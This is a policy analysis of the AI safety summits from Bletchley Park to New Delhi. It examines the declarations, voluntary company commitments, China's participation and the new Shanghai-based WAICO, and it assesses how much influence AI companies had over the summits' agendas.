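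Some of these words seem to have disappeared between the working groups and the declaration. The declaration covers the subject of the "Safe and Trusted AI" group in a passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", and that of the inclusion group in a passage on "access". According to Singh and colleagues, the first group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which is presumably what governments now call the Trusted AI Commons. The missing subjects appear in the separate documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, includes papers on child safety, climate and AI governance, as well as an alliance for inclusion.

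Twenty-five countries and international organisations endorsed the charter on diffusion, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. Documents that few governments endorse are easy to forget, and most of these will need someone to maintain them.

The Impact Commons is a good example. Each entry covers an AI tool already in use and records its results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needs. One entry is about Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. The entries are useful to a ministry deciding what to buy, but a collection of successes can't show how often similar projects fail. Singh and colleagues, whose institute contributed to the Commons, suggest adding failures and warn that the collection could become an unreliable archive without permanent staff and steady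 funding.

### A text settled before the leaders met

The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February shows that India had settled every point of policy nine days before the leaders met. This spared India the late changes that France had made after the EU's vote. It also meant that nothing said at the summit could affect the declaration, including the forecasts about AI that leaders heard there. Perrigo reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told delegates that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AI could match human abilities in general within five years.

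Nolan reports that the declaration was widely expected on Friday 20 February, but India did not release it until late on Saturday. The wording had hardly changed in ten days, so India was probably collecting signatures. On Friday Vaishnaw had expected at least 70 signatories, and on Saturday he announced 88. Four more countries joined later, bringing the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs to 92 names. Singh and colleagues count the EU and the UN's agricultural fund twice, because they treat all 92 names as countries and then add those two.

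Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing from the Indian list. China is on it, although it was barely present at the summit. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text, as did Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. Singh and colleagues see the broad support as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. India did set them, but such a list also suggests that the terms required very little of the signatories. The text does not address the hardest question for developing countries, which is how they can gain influence when, by Nolan's figure, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI.

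### Why Washington signed this time

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI in a speech on the Friday, the day before India announced that his government had endorsed the declaration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and that bureaucracies and central control would slow the adoption of AI. He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear" and described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

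The declaration contained little for him to object to. The words "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", which American officials reportedly disliked in the Paris statement, are absent, as are the references to UN bodies, international frameworks and information integrity. It is unclear whether American officials asked India to avoid these subjects or India guessed that it should, but the objections had been public for a year.

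Some passages are also close to the American position. In the preamble, governments promise to respect national sovereignty, and in the passage on the charter they promise to respect national laws. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Kratsios himself called for rules and other policies that "safeguard the public interest", because he thought people would not use AI they did not trust. He wanted those rules to be national and to cover particular uses of AI.

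The emphasis on sovereignty suited American exporters too, as did the declaration's support for cheaper and wider access to AI. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, and told governments not to wait until they had tried to build everything themselves. In practice, he wanted them to buy American chips and models and run them under their own control. He announced loans and other finance to help developing countries pay for the technology, and a corps of volunteers to help them use it. His delegation, which was there partly to promote exports, included an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

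The United States also had reason to be polite to its host. India joined Pax Silica on the day of the speech, and the two governments announced a partnership in which both promised regulation that favours growth. Refusing to endorse India's declaration the next day would have been awkward.

The Brookings commentators suggest that the endorsement might reveal some American openness to voluntary cooperation. This is possible, but the evidence is weak, because the declaration called for nothing that the United States was not already doing. Kratsios had warned other governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", a description many critics would apply to this text. A better test would be whether Washington takes part in the projects the declaration mentions.

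### Why London signed

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain from the text. In Paris the government had complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. The New Delhi text does not discuss governance. Its passage on security is about AI systems in general and does not mention weapons, terrorism or cyberattacks. If Britain had applied the same tests, it would probably have refused again.

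The official reasons can be partly defended. Britain may have objected less to silence on governance than to the vague promise in Paris to "align" governance efforts, and the New Delhi text makes no promises about governance. The word "security" may also have appealed to British ministers, who had renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

But the largest difference was that the United States signed in New Delhi. Britain would have had to break with the United States to sign in Paris, whereas refusing in New Delhi would have left it alone in the G7. This strengthens the suspicion that the American position heavily influenced Britain's decision in 2025, though it doesn't prove it.

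Britain's own aims had also moved closer to India's. Ministers planned to promote growth, jobs and better public services, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and leader of the delegation, still spoke of "baking in robust and fair safety standards", as Eastern Eye reported, but the declaration his government endorsed contains no such standards.

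### The two company commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. Singh and colleagues count 13 companies. The Asia Group names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had also made the Seoul commitments in 2024.

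**The first pledge is to publish evidence on how people use AI.** Kumar (2026) explains in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that companies will release statistics from usage data after removing personal details and combining many users' records. A company could report, for example, what share of its Indian users ask for help with accounting and how quickly that share is growing. A labour ministry could then see which occupations are changing and adjust its training courses.

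Governments can't easily get this information elsewhere. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI services and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States, so most governments depend on foreign companies for data on how their own citizens use AI. But the statistics can show only that accountants use a chatbot, for example, not whether their employers have stopped hiring. Each company also has data only on its own users and can choose the figures that make it look best.

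**The second pledge is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings.** Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a "massive step forward" but explain why existing tests are poor. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one standard test. Many tests are translated from English and can miss what local users need to know. For example, tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated health test might never check whether a model gives Indian patients good advice about it. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests and independent researchers to run some of them. They also want companies to publish the results, because a company could otherwise run a few weak tests and claim to have met the pledge.

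The two promises, though described in Nolan's article as "a pair of safety commitments", differ in kind from the promises companies made in Seoul. A company that took its Seoul promises seriously might have to give up a dangerous model and the income from it. Under the New Delhi commitments, companies collect information and improve their products, but they would not have to hold back a model, however bad its usage figures or test scores were.

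The New Delhi pledges are also closer to what companies would want to do anyway. A model that works well in Hindi or Swahili attracts more customers, and statistics about growing use are good publicity. This probably made the pledges easier to obtain, and it gives companies a reason to keep them, but it makes it harder to tell what the summit added.

The second pledge does overlap with safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety testing to more languages, which would be valuable if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language. Companies can choose whether to test for this.

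Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied. He said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The companies should publish their first usage statistics by the Geneva summit in June 2027. The Asia Group expects them to report their progress through the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary system that the G7 developed and the OECD runs, in which AI developers describe their own practices.

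## Including China: invitations, signatures and absences

China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although hardly any Chinese delegates came to the summit. In Seoul it had joined the ministers' discussions but endorsed nothing, so its signatures are a poor guide to how much it takes part.

| Summit | Chinese participation | Government texts China endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | A vice-minister, with officials, companies and scientists; no seat at the leaders' session on testing | Bletchley Declaration |
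| Seoul, 2024 | Representatives at the ministers' meeting; no invitation to the leaders' meeting | None |
| Paris, 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, representing President Xi Jinping | Paris statement |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Very few delegates | New Delhi Declaration |

### Why Britain invited China

The British technology ministry explained the invitation to China in a written answer on 17 October 2023 (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023). It argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations.

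Some of the strongest objections came from Rishi Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to reconsider the invitation to China and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). In the passages The Independent quoted, Truss wrote that China had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of state control. She pointed out that Britain was already removing the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network over similar concerns. She also thought "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit.

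Sunak answered on 26 October that a serious strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". A week later, after China had endorsed the declaration, he said that those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought agreement impossible "were wrong". China's signature proved that agreement was possible. Truss had also doubted that China would keep its word, and that remained unresolved, but it matters less for a declaration with almost no promises that anyone could break.

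Her complaint about oppression is harder to dismiss. The Bletchley Declaration supports privacy and human rights. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher who thought that China's use of AI for surveillance conflicted somewhat with the values it endorses in such texts. But leaving China out would not have reduced the surveillance, and the summit was about other dangers.

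It was also unclear whether the United States and China could cooperate at all. On the day of the ministry's written answer, Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that this was close to economic war, and that American diplomats often found China putting its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager of Oxford was more hopeful, noting that Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations.

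### A wide meeting and a smaller one

Britain dealt with the objections partly by dividing the summit. All 28 countries took part on the first day, when they published the declaration. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies to discuss testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had warned beforehand that it might not be "appropriate for China to join" sessions of like-minded countries, according to MR Online.

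This format let China discuss shared dangers without giving it access to everything. Testing an unreleased model can reveal how to misuse it, and American companies would have been very unlikely to share that information with Chinese officials. The smaller meeting also gave Sunak an answer to critics who wanted him to work with allies.

Britain handled the publicity about China's attendance badly. Reuters first reported that Chinese representatives were not in the second day's talks. China's science ministry then announced that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023), Britain had not listed China among the participants and declined to explain why. Wu was also missing from the official photograph. Both accounts could be accurate if Wu joined a session for ministers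 but not the leaders' session on testing. A host can avoid such confusion by agreeing a list of participants for each session with the delegations before publishing it.

CSIS reported that South Korea and Britain used the same invitation list in Seoul and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. This time China did not sign. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* finds the reason unclear but suggests that China may have been reluctant to join arrangements it considered too Western. Brookings refers to the Seoul Declaration, but that came from the leaders' meeting, to which China was not invited. The statement China could have chosen to sign was the ministerial one.

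The dangers described in that statement probably didn't deter China, since it had accepted similar warnings about biotechnology and loss of control six months earlier. The order of the meetings may have mattered more. At Bletchley Park, the full group settled its text before the smaller group met. In Seoul, the leaders of the smaller group met first and published a declaration, and China joined only the next day. China later endorsed the texts in Paris and New Delhi, which were open to every participating government. Governments also committed to less in those texts, so the pattern doesn't prove that the order was decisive, but a host can easily hold the wider meeting first.

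### What China says it wants

At Bletchley Park, Wu said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters. Drexel interpreted a similar remark as a reference to the American chip restrictions. Wu also defended the open release of models, which helps developers in countries that can't build their own and also benefits China.

Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that Wu's delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative at Bletchley Park, along with a larger role for developing countries and an international mechanism open to all. Xi had launched the initiative two weeks earlier. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. China could easily present Britain's smaller meeting as such a group, although Britain did not intend it to obstruct anyone's development.

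China also wants the United Nations to have a central role. In its July 2025 action plan, it called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). In 2024, it sponsored a resolution on AI and development that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. China and Zambia lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that works on the same subject.

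China prefers the UN partly because it puts governments ahead of everyone else. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), says that China favours state-run UN processes over those that give companies and civil society a larger part. The summits have given companies a prominent part from the start, so they suit China less well than a UN meeting would, even when China likes the text.

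Xi repeated all three positions in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) reports that Xi asked for recognition of the UN's role and for help to developing countries. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. These positions serve China's interests because they are all arguments against export controls and groups that exclude China. Many developing countries have their own reasons to agree.

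China's position still shares some ground with the summits' original agenda. Xi wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes human control as a feature of China's plans for AI governance. It adds that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A Western government could agree with China that models should stay under their operators' control but disagree about who should supervise the operators.

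### Chinese companies and scientists

Chinese companies and research organisations attended the Bletchley Park summit alongside officials. The UK government listed Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, as well as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A few days before the summit, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that they had cleared it with officials, because the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome public demands. If so, the paper may reflect official thinking as well as the scientists' own.

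In Seoul, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, while the Chinese government did not endorse even the ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risks. A company pledge can therefore include part of a rival country's industry when that country's government stays out, without the two governments having to negotiate.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. But none of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. So although Zhipu had signed, it had not yet given outsiders a threshold to check.

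The commitments also don't cover the Chinese models that matter most, because neither Alibaba nor Moonshot AI has signed them. In August 2026 Chatham House reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anyone can download and modify Kimi K3. Once a company has released a model this way, it can't recall the copies or make users keep its safeguards, so a promise to assess severe risks before release is especially valuable for such models.

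The Chinese government may impose limits of its own. Officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Blocking downloads could reduce misuse abroad, but it would take away much of what China offers developing countries.

### The empty seats in New Delhi

A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation in New Delhi "almost nonexistent". The summit coincided with Chinese New Year, when many officials and executives are on holiday. Perrigo mentions the holiday and describes China as India's strategic adversary. The holiday and the rivalry probably both played a part. Many people stayed at home because of the holiday, but a government that cared strongly about the meeting could still have sent a prominent minister.

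No Chinese company is named among those that made the New Delhi commitments either. Chinese models have many users abroad, so other governments lost a chance to get data on how those models are used.

China endorsed the declaration anyway. It could do so without sending a delegation because India had settled the text beforehand. Endorsement also required no change in policy, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

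In Seoul, Chinese officials discussed severe risks with other ministers and a Chinese company made a specific promise, yet a ranking of engagement by signatures alone would put New Delhi higher. Engagement is better measured by the seniority of the delegation, the sessions it joins, the experts it nominates and the pledges its companies make. None of these is enough alone, since a senior visitor may only read out a speech. A future host should publish this information next to the list of endorsers, and check the Chinese calendar before fixing a date.

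### The Shanghai conference and China's new organisation

China has held its own World AI Conference in Shanghai every year since 2018. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the 2026 meeting, from 17 to 20 July, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Xi opened it in person for the first time. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and António Guterres spoke at the opening.

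At the previous year's conference, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries then signed the founding agreement, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa.

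Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam soon followed, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it.

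Unlike the summit series, WAICO has a founding treaty and a permanent headquarters, in Shanghai. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Any state may join, and the council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC says WAICO's three priorities are building skills and access to AI in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

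Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather warning system. China made these promises separately from WAICO, but they give governments a practical reason to join it. They are also easier to check than most of what governments endorsed in New Delhi, because the number of trainees can be counted.

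### Whether WAICO competes with the summits

In 2025, Chinese officials presented their proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a "useful supplement" to the UN and other existing bodies, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. But WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members before they negotiate at the UN.

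Nineteen of the 37 countries on SESEC's list also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which suggests that the two groups are not closed camps. The other 18, including Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam, did not endorse it. But no member of the G7 or the EU has joined WAICO, and neither have India, which hosted the latest summit, or Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which are due to host the next two.

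Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. The July signatures made that claim out of date, but the overlap between WAICO's signatories and the countries that endorsed India's declaration fits his broader point that developing countries want to deal with several powers at once. A country can sign WAICO's agreement without accepting China's views on state control, just as it could endorse India's declaration without accepting American views.

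WAICO hardly competes on frontier safety. Its aims include reducing risks, but testing advanced models and setting risk thresholds are not among its three priorities, and few members besides China could do this work. Most frontier developers outside China are based in countries that are not members.

Competition is much more likely over access to AI and its use in development, the main subjects in New Delhi. India's projects depend on volunteers and have no assured funding, while WAICO will have a secretariat and a host government with technology to offer. A ministry with few AI specialists may not have time for both. SESEC also raises the possibility that WAICO members with little technical capacity will adopt Chinese standards, which would make it harder for them to use tools built for other systems.

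It is too early to tell how much WAICO will do, since in November 2026 it was still preparing to become fully operational. The more immediate risk for the Swiss hosts is that China will send its senior people to Shanghai and contribute only its signature in Geneva. The hosts could ask Beijing early who will lead its delegation, and invite Moonshot and Alibaba to make the safety commitments that Zhipu made in Seoul.

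## Giving AI companies a role

Companies build the frontier models, and unless the law requires access, a government can examine a model before release only if its developer agrees. Britain invited OpenAI and Google to Bletchley Park for this reason, and a host that wants Moonshot and Alibaba in Geneva has the same reason. The host needs the companies' cooperation but should not let them decide what the summit is about.

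### What hosts and companies want from each other

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), only the developers could test their models for severe dangers before Britain set up its own testing body, and they had a commercial reason to carry on whatever the tests found. Developers can also act on a result by adding a safeguard or postponing a release. A week before the summit, Sunak acknowledged that Britain's efforts "also depend on collaboration with the AI companies themselves".

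In return, executives get to meet heads of government, influence the wording of promises and take public credit for making them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both mentioned the British institute's tests in documents they published with new models. Before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed that the executives who attend these summits ignore other international meetings on AI governance. They may find the summits more useful than those meetings, or less demanding.

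### The safety policies published for Bletchley Park

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, asked leading developers to describe their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas she asked about:

- rules for managing risk as models become more capable
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave
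- sharing information with governments and users
- security, including protection of model weights
- ways for outsiders to report flaws
- labels for AI-generated material
- research on risks
- monitoring for misuse
- checks on training data

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies on 27 October, five days before the summit. Inflection joined them later. The UK government published its own list of voluntary good practices on the same day, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

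Before the summit opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six policies with the government's 42 practices. They gave two points for each practice a company clearly met and one for each it might have met. Anthropic scored 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published rules for managing risk as its models grew more capable. Microsoft simply referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished. The scores are somewhat harsh if companies had not seen the detailed list when they wrote their answers, and they measure what companies wrote, not what they did.

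MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) was much more critical. MIRI, an American research institute, wants to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI indefinitely, and its reviewers thought none of the companies' policies were close to adequate. They found most of the government's requests reasonable but criticised the government for not asking for independent risk assessments. They also found the companies' answers hard to compare. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another offered up to $20,000, but the reviewers could not tell whether the difference mattered.

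Still, the exercise was an easy success for Britain. It needed no negotiation between governments, and within weeks it gave outsiders documents they could compare. A future host could improve on it by publishing the detailed criteria before companies answer.

### The Bletchley testing agreement

On 2 November 2023 the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU met company executives to discuss testing. The UK government then issued a chair's statement, which records what the participants agreed but carries no signatures. It names nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (with its subsidiary Google DeepMind listed separately), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

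| Point | What participants agreed | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "The next generation" of AI models | Any measure of size or capability |
| Testers | Developers test their own models; governments see that outsiders test models developed in their countries | The terms on which one country may test another's models |
| Timing | Before and after deployment | How long before |
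| Dangers | Harmful capabilities that affect national security, public safety or society | Which tests to use, and what counts as failing |
| Access | Nothing | Whether testers get the weights or only a chat interface |
| Results | Governments plan to share them with countries where the model will be deployed, if this is safe and appropriate | Whether the public sees them |
| Dangerous findings | Nothing | Whether the developer must fix or delay the model |

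No company promises in the statement to hand over a model. Companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but governments made most of the specific plans, such as investing in public testing. Read literally, the text also gives the United States the main responsibility for checking most of these companies' models, because most of the companies develop their models there.

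British ministers described a firmer agreement. Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before their release, and welcomed the companies' decision to deepen Britain's "privileged access". The statement contains no terms for that access, though companies may have promised more in private. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* took the deal to mean that developers would submit their models to testing. UKTN's *Rishi Sunak announces AI model test plan* (2023) reported on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

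Because the text settled so little, the companies and the government soon disagreed about testing, and both could defend their position. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relays a *Financial Times* report that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that the law did not oblige the firms to change or delay a product. The government replied that it "would expect them to take any relevant action" before launch. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that companies had agreed to testing before release.

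### From testing to investment

In Seoul, companies went further by making their own pledges, which included a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. In Paris they were also investors, and Google and Salesforce became core partners in the Current AI foundation. Computing's opinion column *IT Essentials* complained that safety had taken "a backseat" to innovation and investment.

The commercial and political programmes overlapped even more in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) describes a session with Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the heads of more than two dozen companies, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the company's $15 billion AI hub. Modi also held a round table with chief executives. PMIndia's *PM highlights global commitment to responsible AI at CEO Roundtable* lists the round table's subjects as responsible growth in the use of AI,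 international collaboration and economic opportunity.

Executives also met leaders at Bletchley Park, but to discuss how governments would check their products. A leader who hopes for a data centre has a reason to avoid awkward questions about safety, and companies have a reason to present a sale as a public service. The Balanced Economy Project's *India's AI Summit* calls some of the Indian partnerships "sovereign washing", meaning that they appear to build national capability while large technology companies keep most of the value. Whether that is fair depends on the contracts, especially who owns the data and whether the customer can change supplier.

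Photographs strengthened the impression that companies dominated the summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the summit's lasting image as Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, agreed that the photographs suggested a summit about Silicon Valley, but told Nolan that away from the cameras he saw "real hunger" for open-source AI adapted to local cultures.

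### How far companies shaped the agenda

The clearest evidence of company influence comes from the dispute over access to models. TIME reports that the British government negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies and that Sunak announced it in June 2023, before anyone had settled what it meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, partly because other governments, including undemocratic ones, could then have demanded the same. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than pressing them, which gave the companies influence even when they asked for nothing.

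Companies made concessions too. British officials worried that developers could watch the tests on their own computers and adjust a model to pass them. The developers agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In exchange, testers would not type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives expert help with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one.

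At least one of the summits' main ideas also came from industry practice. Anthropic already had a policy on managing risk when the British government recommended such policies in October 2023, and they became the core of the Seoul pledges. The government acknowledged that some developers already followed practices on its list. The companies influenced the summits by example, which need not have involved lobbying.

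Accounts differ on who first proposed the Bletchley Park summit. Ritchie and colleagues report that executives argued for a British-led summit when they met Sunak in May 2023. According to TIME, Britain was already planning one and Sunak invited them. The UK government's official record, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), confirms that the meeting covered existential threats and voluntary safety measures, but mentions neither a summit nor early access to models. TIME's sources also recall Sunak asking why the executives had signed the statement on extinction, which came out six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed it before the meeting, or the sources may have confused the order of events.

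Critics also claim, more broadly, that companies steered the summit towards distant catastrophes and away from regulation. *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* (von Thun, November 2023) criticised the summit for putting the views of large technology companies ahead of civil society's and for dwelling on "far-fetched existential risks". Companies could well prefer that focus, since it draws attention away from harm their products already cause. But the claim that they steered the summit is inferred from this motive, and the timing does not support it well. Ministers had already rejected specific regulation of large models in March, two months before the meeting. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reported that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, told participants at Bletchley Park that governments should not rush to legislate, but Sunak had taken that position the week before.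 At the end of the summit, Sunak accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). The companies probably reinforced a choice he was already inclined to make.

The later summits also show companies' access more clearly than their influence. In Paris, seven technology companies helped to prepare the map of AI governance, but governments left it out of their statement. In New Delhi, the organisers collected the views of more than 100 business leaders in IndiaAI's *The Impact Agenda*, but India had already settled the declaration's wording when Modi met the executives. The declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" suits both companies and the American government. It is unclear who asked for it, because there is no public record of comments on the drafts.

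Hosts have sometimes got companies to do more than they wanted to. Meta published a safety policy at Britain's request even though, in MIRI's review, it was "fighting the brief at several points". Most of the safety frameworks that METR compared appeared after the Seoul pledges, though companies might have published some of them anyway. Before the New Delhi summit, an Indian organiser wanted companies to share data on how people use AI, as Anthropic already did. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes the organiser calling the companies' agreement a "work in progress". Companies then pledged to publish such statistics. Hosts seem to do best when they ask the whole industry to adopt something that one company already does, because the other companies can't easily call it impossible.

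### Whether companies have parity with states

The day before the New Delhi summit opened, Gupta (2026) argued in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that the summit's structure "grants multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments". Gupta, an Indian lawyer who campaigns for digital rights, analysed 793 public events and found that companies and industry associations helped organise about 35% of them, and government bodies about 40%. Executives had their own round table with the prime minister, and no other group outside government had a comparable meeting.

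The Bletchley testing statement supports the charge better than the event count does. It lists companies, including Mistral AI, beside heads of government as participants, while 18 of the 28 countries at the summit, including Brazil and Kenya, had no part in it. The AI Now Institute adds that voluntary promises can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before.

Defenders of the companies' role reply that no rule on frontier AI can work without the companies that develop it. Velasco and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, say it is crucial that leading companies participate, and suggest giving them observer status if only countries can be members. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access his staff had then.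 Companies also don't endorse the governments' declarations, so they don't have the same formal standing as governments.

This is a good argument for having engineers in the room when governments discuss tests, but a poor one for letting companies negotiate their own obligations or announce investments beside a prime minister. Aircraft makers supply regulators with data and expertise, but regulators can still ground a plane. Governments depend on AI developers' goodwill partly because they have chosen not to legislate. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That reflects well on the institute, but it left other governments outside the United States without access. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy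 prime minister, had warned at Bletchley Park that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

### Safeguards for a host

The Swiss hosts have until 21 June 2027 to decide how large a role to give companies. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Companies are stakeholders too, so the phrase leaves open how large their role will be.

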